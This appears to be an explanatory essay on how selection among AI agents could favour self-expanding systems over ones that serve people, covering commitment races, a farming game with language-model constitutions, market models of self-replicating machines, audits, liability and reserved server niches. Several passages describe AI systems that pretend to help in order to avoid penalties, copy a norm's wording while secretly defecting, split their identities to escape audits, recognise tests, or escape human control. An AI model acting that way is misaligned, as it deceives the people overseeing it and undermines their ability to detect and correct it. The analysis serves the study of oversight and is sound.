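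Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described how commitment could go wrong among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and usually give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

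Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, so the first need not be the earlier in time. An agent that studies its rival carefully may discover a commitment that it then has to give in to. The agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that both commit to punishing bullying but define it differently. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

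These definitions can conflict when one side has limited wants. Suppose a bounded agent and an expansionist are dividing 100 units, the bounded agent needs only 30, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives the bounded agent all 30 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 23 and the expansionist about 77, so that each gets 77 per cent of its maximum. If the bounded agent has committed to fight for 30 and the expansionist to fight for 77, they will fight because their demands exceed the total by 7 units, even though both would prefer either division to a fight.

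Kokotajlo argued that even capable AI systems could make such a mistake, because the pressure to commit early could make them act before they had thought enough to foresee it. He also answered the objection that people seldom carry out devastating threats. People cannot easily bind themselves for life, he said, but an AI system could alter its own code, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

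AI agents are hard to inspect, which weakens both their threats and their promises, but not necessarily to the same extent. In the example of the shop's books, the accounting agent should give up 5 of its 30 units if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the attack is automatic. In the earlier bargaining example, a bounded agent thinking about the months ahead should rely on the promise of 30 units only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-two chance that the promise will be kept. With these numbers, if each agent put the chance at one in three, the threat would work but the promise would not.

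### Reducing the harm from early commitments

An agent could commit to reserving its best terms for rivals that visibly accept a fair division. This would give rivals a reason to cooperate, whereas always giving way to stubborn rivals encourages every rival to be stubborn. But the two sides may still disagree about what is fair.

In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that in such disagreements an agent should sometimes accept less than it considers fair, but not often enough for the other side to profit from asking for more. Suppose the bounded agent considers 30 units fair and the expansionist insists on 77 instead of 70. The bounded agent accepts with a probability just below 70/77, or about 91 per cent. The expansionist then gets slightly less than 70 on average, so it gains nothing by insisting. The two fight about 9 per cent of the time instead of every time. If the expansionist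 insisted on 94 units, they would fight about a quarter of the time. The rule cannot deter an expansionist that bound itself to its demand before learning of the rule.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might serve the more limited purpose of preventing a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

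Surrogate goals would make failed threats less destructive. The accounting agent might commit to treat the deletion of a worthless dummy file exactly as it would the deletion of the shop's books. The expansionist could then demand the same 5 units by threatening the dummy file, and if it carried out the threat, the shop would lose nothing. The expansionist would have little reason to object, but it would first have to verify that the accounting agent would pay as readily to save the dummy file as to save the books.

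## Agents that trade only with those who keep a norm

Bounded agents that recognise one another still lose ground if they spend half their output on something other than growth. Refusing to trade with expansionists could change this by leaving them less to reinvest. Chassang tests the idea in his farming game, where no farm can brew beer alone. A selfish farm keeps all its beer for expansion, but it can't brew any if nobody will trade with it.

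The farms that share their beer in this game are altruists, not bounded agents. An altruist that brews ten times as much sends humans ten times as much, and it never has enough. But altruists, like bounded agents, are at a disadvantage because they reinvest less than their rivals. The results therefore apply fairly directly to a bounded agent that spends a fixed fraction of its output on its own purpose, and less well to one that stops reinvesting altogether.

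### How a round works

Each round randomly pairs every barley farm with a hops farm. Each farm sees the other's type and then accepts or refuses the trade. If both accept, both get beer; otherwise neither does. Each farm then sends a share s of its beer to humans and uses the rest to compete for vacant farms.

In the mathematical version, every harvest is the same size, and a list of yes-or-no traits stands in for the written constitution. One trait is whether the farm shares with humans. The others are conditions that it sets for its trading partners. A farm's fitness is

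fitness = (1 − s) × (chance that it and its partner both accept)

With s = 1/2, an altruist's fitness is at most 0.5, even if everyone trades with it. A selfish farm has s = 0, so its fitness is its chance of finding a willing partner. It falls behind the altruists only if more than half of the farms it meets refuse to trade with it.

### Why a chain of checks unravels

The simplest boycott is the rule "trade only with farms that share". If every farm shares and follows this rule, a selfish newcomer finds no partners. But a newcomer that shares and trades with anybody does exactly as well as the rest, because the others accept it and there are no selfish farms for it to refuse. Selection does not remove such newcomers, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once more than half of the farms trade with anybody, a selfish farm does better than the sharers and spreads.

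A further rule, "trade only with farms that check their partners", would stop this drift, but nobody would check whether farms follow it. Chassang's first proposition extends this point to any finite chain of such rules. A farm that drops the last rule loses no partners and may gain some, so the population is not evolutionarily stable. Once the last rule is gone, farms can drop the one before it for the same reason.

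A population of selfish farms has no such weak point, because a newcomer that shares reinvests less than the others, and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

### A rule that covers itself

Chassang's "altruistic norm enforcer" closes the gap by trading only with farms that keep the whole norm, including this rule about whom to trade with. A farm that drops any part of the norm, even the part about checking, loses its trading partners. The effect is similar to that of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with copies of itself.

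The second proposition shows that this norm resists rare invaders. Let u be the invaders' share of the farms. Enforcers trade only with each other, so their fitness is (1 − s)(1 − u). Invaders can trade only among themselves, so theirs is at most u. The enforcers do better as long as

u < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

When farms send half their beer to humans, selfish farms need to make up more than a third of all farms to take over. Out of 100 farms, up to 33 selfish ones would die out, but 34 would take over.

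A more generous norm is easier to overturn. Invaders would need about 47 per cent of the farms to take over if farms sent a tenth of their beer to humans, but about 9 per cent if farms sent nine tenths. The threshold is zero for farms that reinvest nothing, so a boycott cannot protect a bounded agent that stops reinvesting entirely, at least in a world where places keep falling vacant and go to whoever bids for them.

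### When mutations never stop

The third proposition concerns stochastic stability. Suppose farms occasionally switch type, with switches equally likely in both directions. If switches are very rare, nearly all farms are of one type nearly all the time. Now and then the descendants of a single mutant take over. For a population of N farms, Chassang derives the chances of this:

one selfish farm replaces all enforcers: 1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1)

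one enforcer replaces all selfish farms: ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N − 1)

With ten farms and s = 1/2, a lone selfish farm takes over the population about once in 38 attempts, and a lone enforcer once in 19,683. Because a selfish takeover is 512 times as likely as an enforcer takeover, the population is made up of enforcers only about 0.2 per cent (1/513) of the time in the long run. Selfish farms take over more easily because they have the advantage once they pass one third of the population, whereas enforcers have to pass two thirds.

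Chassang thinks this helps explain why the norm collapses in his simulation. But the long run may be extremely long, because with 100 farms the same formula gives a lone selfish farm about four chances in a billion billion. For the norm to collapse within 100 rounds, many farms must turn selfish at about the same time, so that they reach the one-third threshold together instead of descending from a single mutant.

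He also considers equal switching rates optimistic, because a written principle about humans can be weakened, qualified or forgotten in many ways, and few rewrites would restore it exactly. But language models are trained on a good deal of text about charity and business ethics, so they may sometimes start sharing again without being prompted.

### Enforcing the norm only from a majority

Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they give away beer and refuse most of their possible partners. Chassang's "pragmatic norm enforcers" instead adjust their behavior to how common they are. When they are rare, they trade with everybody and share no beer. Once they pass one threshold, they trade only with each other, and once they pass a higher one, they also begin to share, giving more as their majority grows.

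Chassang illustrates this with thresholds of 50 per cent for refusing trade, 85 per cent for starting to share and 95 per cent for sharing the full half. The table uses these values to compare the beer each kind of farm reinvests, where 1 is all the beer from a successful trade.

| Norm keepers among all farms | Unconditional enforcer | Selfish farm facing unconditional enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Selfish farm facing pragmatic enforcers |
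|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 per cent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90 per cent | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Pragmatic enforcers never reinvest less than their selfish rivals. By the fourth proposition, they therefore make up the whole population at least half the time in the long run, whatever its size. The proposition requires that they refuse trade only when they are a majority and start sharing no earlier than they start refusing. Where the full share is one half, they must also wait until they make up at least two thirds of the farms.

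With these thresholds, pragmatic enforcers hold a population of ten about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for unconditional enforcers. A lone pragmatic enforcer takes over a population of selfish farms about one time in seven, while a lone selfish farm takes over a population of pragmatic enforcers about one time in 665.

Conditional enforcement also withstands a coordinated attack better. Suppose 34 farms in 100 abandon the norm in the same round. Unconditional enforcers would lose, because they would reinvest 0.33 each and the defectors 0.34. Pragmatic enforcers would stop sharing but keep refusing to trade with the defectors, so they would reinvest 0.66 each and recover. Humans would receive nothing until the norm keepers were back above 85 per cent.

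Chassang checked the result by adding a third type of farm, altruists, which share but enforce nothing. The norm can then decay more easily, because enforcers can first become altruists and then selfish farms. In a calculation with 30 farms, of which 12 change hands each round, pragmatic enforcement still held up far better than the unconditional kinds.

### The simulation with language models

The altruist constitution was one of four that Chassang tested in his simulation with gpt-6-luna. He ran the simulation ten times for each constitution, with 100 rounds per run. Each run had 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and all of them started with the same constitution.

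Every round, each farm chose between two seeds. Five colours of seed had different yields, which varied from farm to farm, and a sixth kind was rotten. After trading, each farm sent humans from none to all of its beer, in steps of 10 per cent. Forty farms then changed hands, and each new farm inherited the winner's constitution and usually its knowledge of seeds.

The constitution was a farm's only memory from one round to the next. It had a one-in-four chance of being rewritten, and for that rewrite the model was given only the farm's latest round. In the general revision that followed, the model was instructed to keep existing principles and add new observations. A constitution could hold up to ten principles of up to 50 words each. Chassang set high rates of replacement and rewriting to speed up evolution and save money.

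All four constitutions told farms to avoid rotten seeds. They differed in these rules:

- **Altruist:** return at least half the beer to humans.
- **Altruistic enforcer:** do the same, and reject partners that do not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners that have no trading restrictions, or that do not require their own partners to be selective, "including a rule like this one".
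- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return half if the partner commits to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. Apply all the trading restrictions only if farms returned more than 40 per cent on average in the last round. If they returned less, require only that a partner returns something.

The pragmatic constitution is milder than the mathematical one, whose followers share nothing when they are in a minority. It also uses the partner's commitment and an overall average, which a real agent might plausibly know, instead of a count of every type.

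The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error shows roughly how much each average would vary if Chassang repeated the ten runs.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% (0.7) | 2,371 (114) | 17,016 (34) | 99.1% (0.1) |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% (1.2) | 3,412 (177) | 15,787 (72) | 91.8% (0.4) |
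| Norm enforcer | 26.7% (1.9) | 3,472 (246) | 13,034 (173) | 76.3% (1.0) |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% (1.6) | 4,334 (194) | 13,162 (182) | 76.5% (1.0) |

Refusing trade helped humans even though it wasted harvests. Pragmatic enforcers brewed 23 per cent less beer than altruists but sent humans 83 per cent more.

The self-referring rule made less difference here than it does in the theory. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. But they sent almost the same amount of beer as altruistic enforcers, because they turned down so many trades. Relaxing the rule in bad times brought a clearer gain.

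Results with other models were similar. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open-weight model, the shares were 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang ran each of two versions of the rewriting procedure once. Pragmatic enforcers came first both times, with about 40 per cent, but norm enforcers fell behind altruistic enforcers in one version. The advantage of conditional enforcement therefore looks fairly robust within this game, unlike that of self-reference.

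None of the constitutions stopped the decline. By the last twenty rounds, altruistic enforcers and norm enforcers sent humans about as small a share as altruists did. Pragmatic enforcers sent a larger share than the other two kinds of enforcer throughout, but their share also kept falling. Farms were still rejecting many trades at the end, so the boycott was still preventing trade after much of its benefit had gone.

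A good part of the decline may have come from the rewriting. Each rewrite fell on one of ten slots, some of them empty, so any given principle was hit about once in 40 rounds. Over 100 rounds, a principle would escape every rewrite in only about 8 per cent of lines of descent. The enforcers' constitutions also mention returning beer to humans more than once, the pragmatic one most often, so a single rewrite would remove less of the commitment. This might explain some of their advantage. Repeating the sharing principle equally often in every constitution would separate the effect of repetition from that of the boycott.

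### Punishment in human groups

People also punish those who break norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they will never meet the offender again. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) asked how this habit could have evolved. Their explanation, as Chassang describes it, is that punishment sustains cooperation within a group, which then does better than other groups. This fits an experiment by Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, where people were more willing to punish defectors when their group was competing with another.

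Competition between groups can support punishment among humans, but it would work against the farms' norm, because that norm slows the growth of the group that keeps it.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that human punishment does not need competition between groups. It models people who punish only some of the time. If each member of a group of 25 has a 10 per cent chance of punishing a free rider, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will. But unlike the farms, these people share in the cooperation that their punishment produces.

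Human enforcement does resemble the pragmatic kind in that it can depend on how many others are willing to punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled people who signal that they are willing to punish, then do so only if enough others have signalled too. When they are few, they hold back, so their only loss comes from signalling. In the model, such punishers can spread even from small numbers if group members are as closely related as in hunter-gatherer societies. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, saw coordinated punishment develop over successive groups of ten students, as each group passed on written advice or some of its members to the next.

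Rules that refer to themselves have a weaker human parallel in the punishment of those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubted that people do this and said the idea "seems like a mathematical trick". Language models can at least read a rule that refers to itself, although the smaller models in Chassang's tests struggled to interpret their partners' restrictions and needed summaries.

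Henrich and Boyd proposed that a slight tendency to copy the majority can also stop the unravelling. When nearly everyone cooperates, there is seldom anyone to punish, so people gain very little by leaving punishment to others, and a weak tendency to conform is enough to keep them punishing. The same tendency might hold a finite chain of trading rules together, since a farm gains nothing by dropping the last rule while everyone shares. Chassang's new farms copy the constitution of the farm that won them, not the most common one. Copying the most common one would, however, preserve a selfish majority just as effectively as a sharing one.

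### What the protection depends on

The farms in this game do not plan. Each follows the constitution it inherited, so the prospect of losing partners deters none of them. A boycott works only by leaving selfish farms with fewer successors. Chassang worked out in advance that unconditional enforcers would collapse when in the minority, and he wrote a constitution to avoid this. His results therefore better support the idea that people can design lasting norms for agents than the idea that agents would adopt such norms for themselves.

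One experiment suggests that language-model agents would be poor at designing such norms. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside optimiser evolved for them. The agents played a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. In one run, the optimiser produced a rule requiring each agent to spend a token on punishing anyone who had just contributed less than 10. In another, the agents agreed on a minimum contribution and wrote that any shortfall would be deducted automatically, although nothing in the simulation could deduct it. The paper's explanation is that groups governing themselves are reluctant to punish their own members.

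Expansionists may also have designers. In Chassang's simulation, nobody writes a constitution to defeat the norm, and selfish principles appear only through rewriting. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes a way to study a more hostile contest. Two factions of agents each follow a constitution, and a search guided by a language model rewrites the constitutions in turn to score well against the opponent's latest version. Such a search might find loopholes that random rewriting would miss. For example, a farm could promise 40 per cent of its beer "to humans" and send it all to its owner's investment fund.

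The boycott also works only if partners can read and trust each other's constitutions. A selfish farm could copy the norm's wording but keep all its beer. With a sharing rate of one half, it would grow faster than the enforcers if it deceived more than half of its partners. Chassang suggests that agents could judge each other by past choices instead of constitutions. That would expose a farm that had never shared, but not one that planned to stop sharing once it was large.

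Random pairing also protects the norm, because a few selfish farms rarely meet one another and so die out. If selfish farms could arrange for more than half of their meetings to be with each other, they would outgrow the enforcers, however few selfish farms there were. Real agents can often look for partners online, so expansionists might easily arrange to trade with each other. A boycott would then have to cover whatever they use to find each other, such as a marketplace or a search service.

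Expansionists may not need partners. Chassang acknowledges that populations of agents can discipline themselves only while production remains largely decentralised. In his game, a selfish farm that could grow both crops would outgrow the enforcers if, working alone, it brewed more than half as much beer as it would by trading. He adds that production could stay decentralised even if a few companies supplied most of the language models, as long as many separate agents used those models. But an expansionist that buys its suppliers or copies their skills still escapes the boycott.

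With thresholds of 50 and 85 per cent, pragmatic enforcers send humans nothing until the enforcers hold a large majority, so the norm that lasts offers the least when it is most needed. Chassang argues that a principle that yields under pressure may survive better than one whose followers die out for it. However, a bounded agent built this way would keep expanding for as long as expansionists were common, which is also the drawback of an agent that relies on strategy-stealing.

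The rule might also disappear while it was out of use. When pragmatic enforcers are in a minority, they reinvest exactly as much as selfish farms, so selection does not preserve the sharing rule they are not applying. If farms lost the rule a hundred times as often as they regained it, the pragmatic enforcers' share in the ten-farm example would fall from 99 per cent to about 49 per cent. Designers would therefore do better to introduce the norm while most agents can still be made to follow it, and to protect its text from revision, something Chassang's farms could not do.

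## Market prices and hidden differences between AI systems

Farms in the farming game have to police one another because people have no control over them. Where people still buy the machines and pay for the electricity, prices might restrain the machines instead, since buyers can pay less for one that uses its output to copy itself. Ely and Szentes (2024) modelled such a market in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Chassang considers it the work closest to his own, but in their model people stay in charge, and the failure is a collapse in the production of goods for people.

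### Machines that make machines

Each firm in the model runs one machine, which is a unit of hardware with software installed. The firm decides how much electricity to buy, if any. The software determines how the output is used, putting the first *h* units into new machines and the rest into goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that made it. Production uses up the old machine, so each machine must leave one replacement to keep the number steady. The total supply of electricity is fixed.

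Take an invented economy with 100 units of electricity, in which a machine that receives e units produces

output = 4e / (1 + e)

People do best when 100 machines run on 1 unit of electricity each. Every machine then produces 2 units of output, one for its replacement and one for people. With 300 machines, each would receive a third of a unit and produce just enough to replace itself, leaving nothing for people.

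A machine with h = 1 is a bounded agent, because it replaces itself and then works for people. A machine with h = 1.1 also stops copying itself eventually, but its descendants multiply by 1.1 every round as long as they have enough electricity, so the line as a whole is expansionist.

### When buyers can read the software

Suppose first that buyers know every machine's *h*, so each type can have its own price. In the example, electricity, goods and machines with *h* up to 1 each sell for 1 per unit, and machines with a higher *h* are worth nothing.

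A firm with an h = 1 machine pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, then sells the replacement for 1 and the goods for 1, so it breaks even. A firm with an h = 1.1 machine gets it for nothing but cannot sell the copies. If it pays 1 for electricity, it has 0.9 units of goods to sell and loses 0.1. The firm does better leaving the machine unplugged, so the line dies out.

By the first theorem, an efficient market can be evolutionarily stable when software is fully transparent, but this does not mean that transparency always protects people. If every machine sold for 1, the firm with the h = 1.1 machine would earn 1.1 from copies and 0.9 from goods. It would break even like the other firms, so it would lose nothing by keeping the machine running, and the line would spread. Buyers have to recognise self-promoting machines and also pay less for them.

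### When buyers see only a noisy signal

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and receive the same amount of electricity. Machines with h = 1.1 then outgrow the others. By the second theorem, the only stable equilibrium in this case is one in which machines produce only machines.

The market can settle only where each machine makes exactly one copy, either because its software stops there or because it has too little electricity to make more. If every machine made 1.01 copies, the number of machines would rise by 1 per cent a round while the supply of electricity stayed the same, so there is no stable outcome with slightly selfish machines and slightly fewer goods. Ely and Szentes compare the two stable outcomes but do not trace the path between them.

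The third theorem covers the case they think most relevant in practice, in which buyers can measure a machine's conduct imperfectly. Before buying a new machine, they see a signal of how many machines its maker produced:

signal = number of machines made + random error

The error lies between −a and a. Machines with h = 1 therefore give signals between 1 − a and 1 + a. As self-promoting machines are too rare to affect prices, buyers pay the same for any machine with a signal in that range. They can be sure that something is wrong only when a signal exceeds 1 + a. Suppose they then react as harshly as possible and scrap all the copies that machine made. A machine that makes 1 + d copies grows at the rate

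growth per round = (1 + d) × (1 − chance that buyers catch it)

For example, if a = 0.2 and the density of errors falls linearly to zero at the limit, the chance of catching the machine is 12.5d² for deviations d up to 0.2.

| Deviation (d) | Copies made | Chance that buyers catch it | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 12.5% | 0.963 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.125% | 1.009 |

The larger deviation becomes less common and the smaller one spreads. When the deviation shrinks to a tenth, the number of extra copies also falls to a tenth, but the chance of being caught falls to a hundredth. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. In the earlier inspection example, buyers had to recognise half the expansionists to stop them spreading. Here they need to catch only about one in 100 of the machines with a deviation of 0.01, but they catch about one in 800.

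More precise signals do not change the outcome. If a were 0.02, buyers would catch the 0.01 deviation often enough to stop it, but a deviation of 0.0005 would still spread. According to the third theorem, any imperfection in the signal leaves only one stable equilibrium, in which human consumption is zero. Machines and electricity are then worthless, and people continue to supply electricity but receive nothing in return.

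Greater precision slows the spread of deviations, an effect the theorem leaves out. With a = 0.2, the most successful deviation gains about 1.9 per cent a round and takes about 240 rounds to grow from one machine in 10,000 to one in 100. With a = 0.02, it gains 0.02 per cent a round and takes about 23,000 rounds. If a round took a week, this growth would take less than five years in the first case and more than four centuries in the second.

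### An experiment with token prices

Nobody has run Ely and Szentes's economy with real machines, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how prices select among language-model agents. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, each solved one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. They started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents could not plan for the market because they did not know the rules and received no feedback.

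One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Another charged agents 1 for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, with no fine for errors. The average agent there initially used 309 tokens, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes. In a comparison group with random replacement and no payments, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise may have been chance, but it makes the rewriting alone an unlikely cause of the fall in the second market.

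The charge selected agents that used less computing power, as someone hoping to favour bounded agents might want, but these agents were also bad at their work. The market did not price this trait, although it could have been measured perfectly. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers try to price the harmful trait but cannot measure it finely enough. Both the model and the experiment show how a market can favour a trait that nobody wants, a danger that Boudry and Friederich think foresighted selection can avoid.

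### What the result depends on

Several assumptions carry the third theorem:

- Copying errors can be arbitrarily small.
- Measurement errors thin out towards their limit, or have no limit.
- Every firm takes prices as given and considers only its own profit.
- A machine's price depends on one signal about the machine that made it, and on nothing about earlier generations or other copies.
- No regulator steps in, and nobody can recall a whole line or rewrite its software.

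The second assumption matters more than it seems to. If errors were equally likely anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, buyers would catch 2.5 per cent of the machines with a deviation of 0.01, which more than cancels their 1 per cent gain. With errors that cut off this abruptly, no deviation could spread.

Buyers could create a sharp edge themselves by being stricter. In the example with thinning errors, suppose they scrapped every machine with a signal above 1.16 instead of 1.2. They would lose 2 per cent of the copies made by h = 1 machines, but 3.1 per cent of those made by machines with a deviation of 0.01. That is enough to stop this deviation and every other. But a machine with a signal of 1.17 almost certainly has good software, so any firm could buy it at a discount and make a profit. Firms acting separately would soon bid its price back up. One buyer's foresight therefore achieves little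 unless the others keep to the same limit.

The first assumption matters because a tiny deviation in every machine is hard to see. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume something else and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, each copy of an AI system either helps people, which costs it a fraction *c* of what it could have spent on replication, or keeps everything. People reward a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal yield. Selection favours lines whose copies always help if *s* is more than one half and

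(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If helping costs 10 per cent and people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. In this model, a line that cheats a little has a few copies that keep everything, and people can recognise those copies as easily as any other cheat. If fewer copies cheat, the line's loss shrinks only as fast as its gain. Which model fits better depends on whether real agents drift by taking slightly too much all the time or far too much occasionally.

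People in Lo and Zhao's model can also favour helpful lines by restoring them first after a failure that hits all copies at once, but this is a weaker incentive. If such failures occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping puts a line at a 10 per cent disadvantage, restoration alone supports at most one helpful action in five, and fewer once AI systems can restore themselves.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen, who had asked for a formal model, welcomed this one and proposed changes. He wrote that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. That would limit their number, but if costs rose equally for all machines, the self-promoting ones would still outgrow the rest. He also wanted the model to include richer contracts than "destroy the mutant machine, if detected", and mutants that grow at the expense of other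 machines instead of people. The owners of those other machines would then have a reason to resist.

Perhaps the least realistic feature of the model is that nobody reacts as goods disappear. Long before consumption reached zero, people would notice the number of machines rising and the supply of goods falling. They could not tell from these totals which machines were responsible, but they would have a reason to pay to find out.

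### Testing machines and auditing lines

A buyer could test a machine more times before using it. With the errors in the example, the average of 600 trials would put a deviation of 0.01 three standard errors from normal, enough for the buyer to be fairly sure of it. Detecting a deviation of 0.001 with the same confidence would take 60,000 trials.

But a firm has little reason to pay for these tests. When machines sell for 1, a firm with a deviation of 0.01 earns 1.01 from copies and 0.99 from goods, the same total as its rivals. The harm comes later and affects everyone. Lo and Zhao find the same difficulty with rewards. People who reward only helpful systems bear the burden of doing so, while everyone benefits. Even when these people gain something extra themselves, the habit survives only if enough others already share it.

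Buyers could split the cost by pooling what they learn. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes markets in which feedback from early customers guides later ones, and notes that the feedback's value depends on what the platform observes and shares. Pooling suits software because thousands of firms may run identical copies, so each firm's experience is another trial of the same system.

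A lineage audit would use this by judging all the copies of one version, and their unaltered descendants, together. In the model, a signal above 1.2 counts against only the copies that one machine made. If it led buyers to scrap the entire line, a line of 2,400 machines with a deviation of 0.01 would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught in any given round, although each machine's chance is one in 800. A small line might escape for a while, but it would be caught as it grew.

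Markets may also leave fewer lines of descent to audit. Pilgrim and colleagues found that in eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. An auditor could then concentrate on one line, but recalling it would shut down the whole market.

The audit fails if nobody knows which machines are related. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which one seller uses many identities, with different writing styles, to pass off poor goods as better ones. Buyers see reputations and their own last ten purchases, but not the goods' true quality. A self-promoting line could similarly split its record to look like hundreds of small, unrelated lines. Buyers cannot treat a missing history as proof of wrongdoing, because new agents also start with little public experience, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out.

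Tests can also measure the wrong quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) studies how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality. Some of the poor systems in the study have the same measured accuracy as good ones, so people cannot identify them from an accuracy label. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose measuring a model's preferences by having it play games with real incentives before deployment. An expansionist bookkeeping agent might reveal its expansionist preferences in such a game even if its accounts were perfect, provided it did not recognise the game as a test.

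### Liability for makers

Market prices do not give firms a reason to test AI systems, but legal liability would. The forum post *alignment as equilibrium design* applies the economist Gary Becker's model of crime to AI. In that model, an offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

The difficulty is the low chance of detection. If checking a copy costs one hundredth of a machine's price, and a firm knows that an unchecked copy would deviate by 0.01 and have a one-in-800 chance of being caught, the firm saves money by skipping the check unless the fine is at least the price of 8 machines. For a deviation of 0.001, which is less likely to be caught, the fine would have to be the price of 800 machines. Liability that rests on single signals therefore has the same weakness as prices.

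Liability for a whole line works better. A developer that sells 10,000 copies of one version can expect about 12 of them to exceed the limit in the first round if the deviation is 0.01. It also needs to check the version only once, so the cost per copy is very low. The law would have to settle who counts as the maker when machines build machines, since the firm that ran the parent machine may never have seen its software.

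Very heavy penalties for selfishness can favour AI systems that only pretend to help people. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. People misjudge one system in ten, and the penalty is a cut in the growth of any system they judge selfish. Honest help does best only if the cut is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Open selfishness does best below that range. Pretence does best above it because a system that pretends avoids the penalty altogether, while an honest one sometimes suffers it by mistake.

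### A limited number of approved designs

Buyers could also inspect the software instead of its output. If only a few designs were approved, a firm could compare the cryptographic hash of a machine's file with that of the approved version. A change that produced a deviation of 0.001 would then be as easy to detect as one that produced a deviation of 0.1, so small deviations would lose the advantage that the third theorem depends on. The check would also catch copying errors, so they would no longer create new variants for selection to act on.

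Someone would still have to make sure that the approved designs were not self-promoting. That is more practical than testing every machine, because an approval body could run 60,000 trials on one design and apply the results to all its copies. If only one approved design had a deviation too small for the body to find, that design would slowly gain on the others.

The comparison also covers only what is in the file. If an agent keeps notes or rewrites its own instructions, as the accounting agent did, its behavior can drift while its approved software stays the same. To catch this, the body would have to approve the notes too or erase them regularly, and the shop would lose anything useful the agent had learned.

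## Rules and enforcement that could keep a place for bounded agents

A body that approves designs could also decide how many agents of each kind may run. Suppose the bookkeeping agents in a city share 100 servers, and the city reserves 30 of them for bounded agents. This rule doesn't depend on buyers noticing small differences between machines, but the city has to define and defend the reserved share.

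### What a protected niche needs

The entitlement has to be definite. If the city promises 30 servers and the total later grows to 1,000, bounded agents will hold only 3 per cent of them. If it promises 30 per cent, the number of servers they hold will grow with the total, but agents with limited needs may leave most of those servers idle, and other users will want them.

The city also has to limit the sale of rights to servers. A shop can make money by selling its right to an expansionist, but if every shop does so, the niche disappears without anyone breaking a rule.

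Someone must be able to tell an agent from its copies. Otherwise, if each bounded agent may claim one reserved server, an agent that makes 30 copies of itself can claim them all.

Finally, the city has to detect violations and impose penalties that outweigh the gain from growth. The less often it detects them, the larger the penalties have to be.

### How much a levy would have to take

In the seven-round example, bounded agents reinvest half their output and expansionists reinvest all of it, so the ratio of expansionists to bounded agents doubles every round. Suppose a regulator charges a levy on what expansionists reinvest. If it detects a fraction d of them and takes a fraction t of their reinvestment, the ratio changes each round by a factor of

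2 × (1 − d · t)

The ratio stays constant when d · t = 0.5, so the levy has to take half of expansionist reinvestment on average.

| Expansionists detected | Share the levy must take from those caught |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 83.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 40 per cent | Even 100 per cent is too little |

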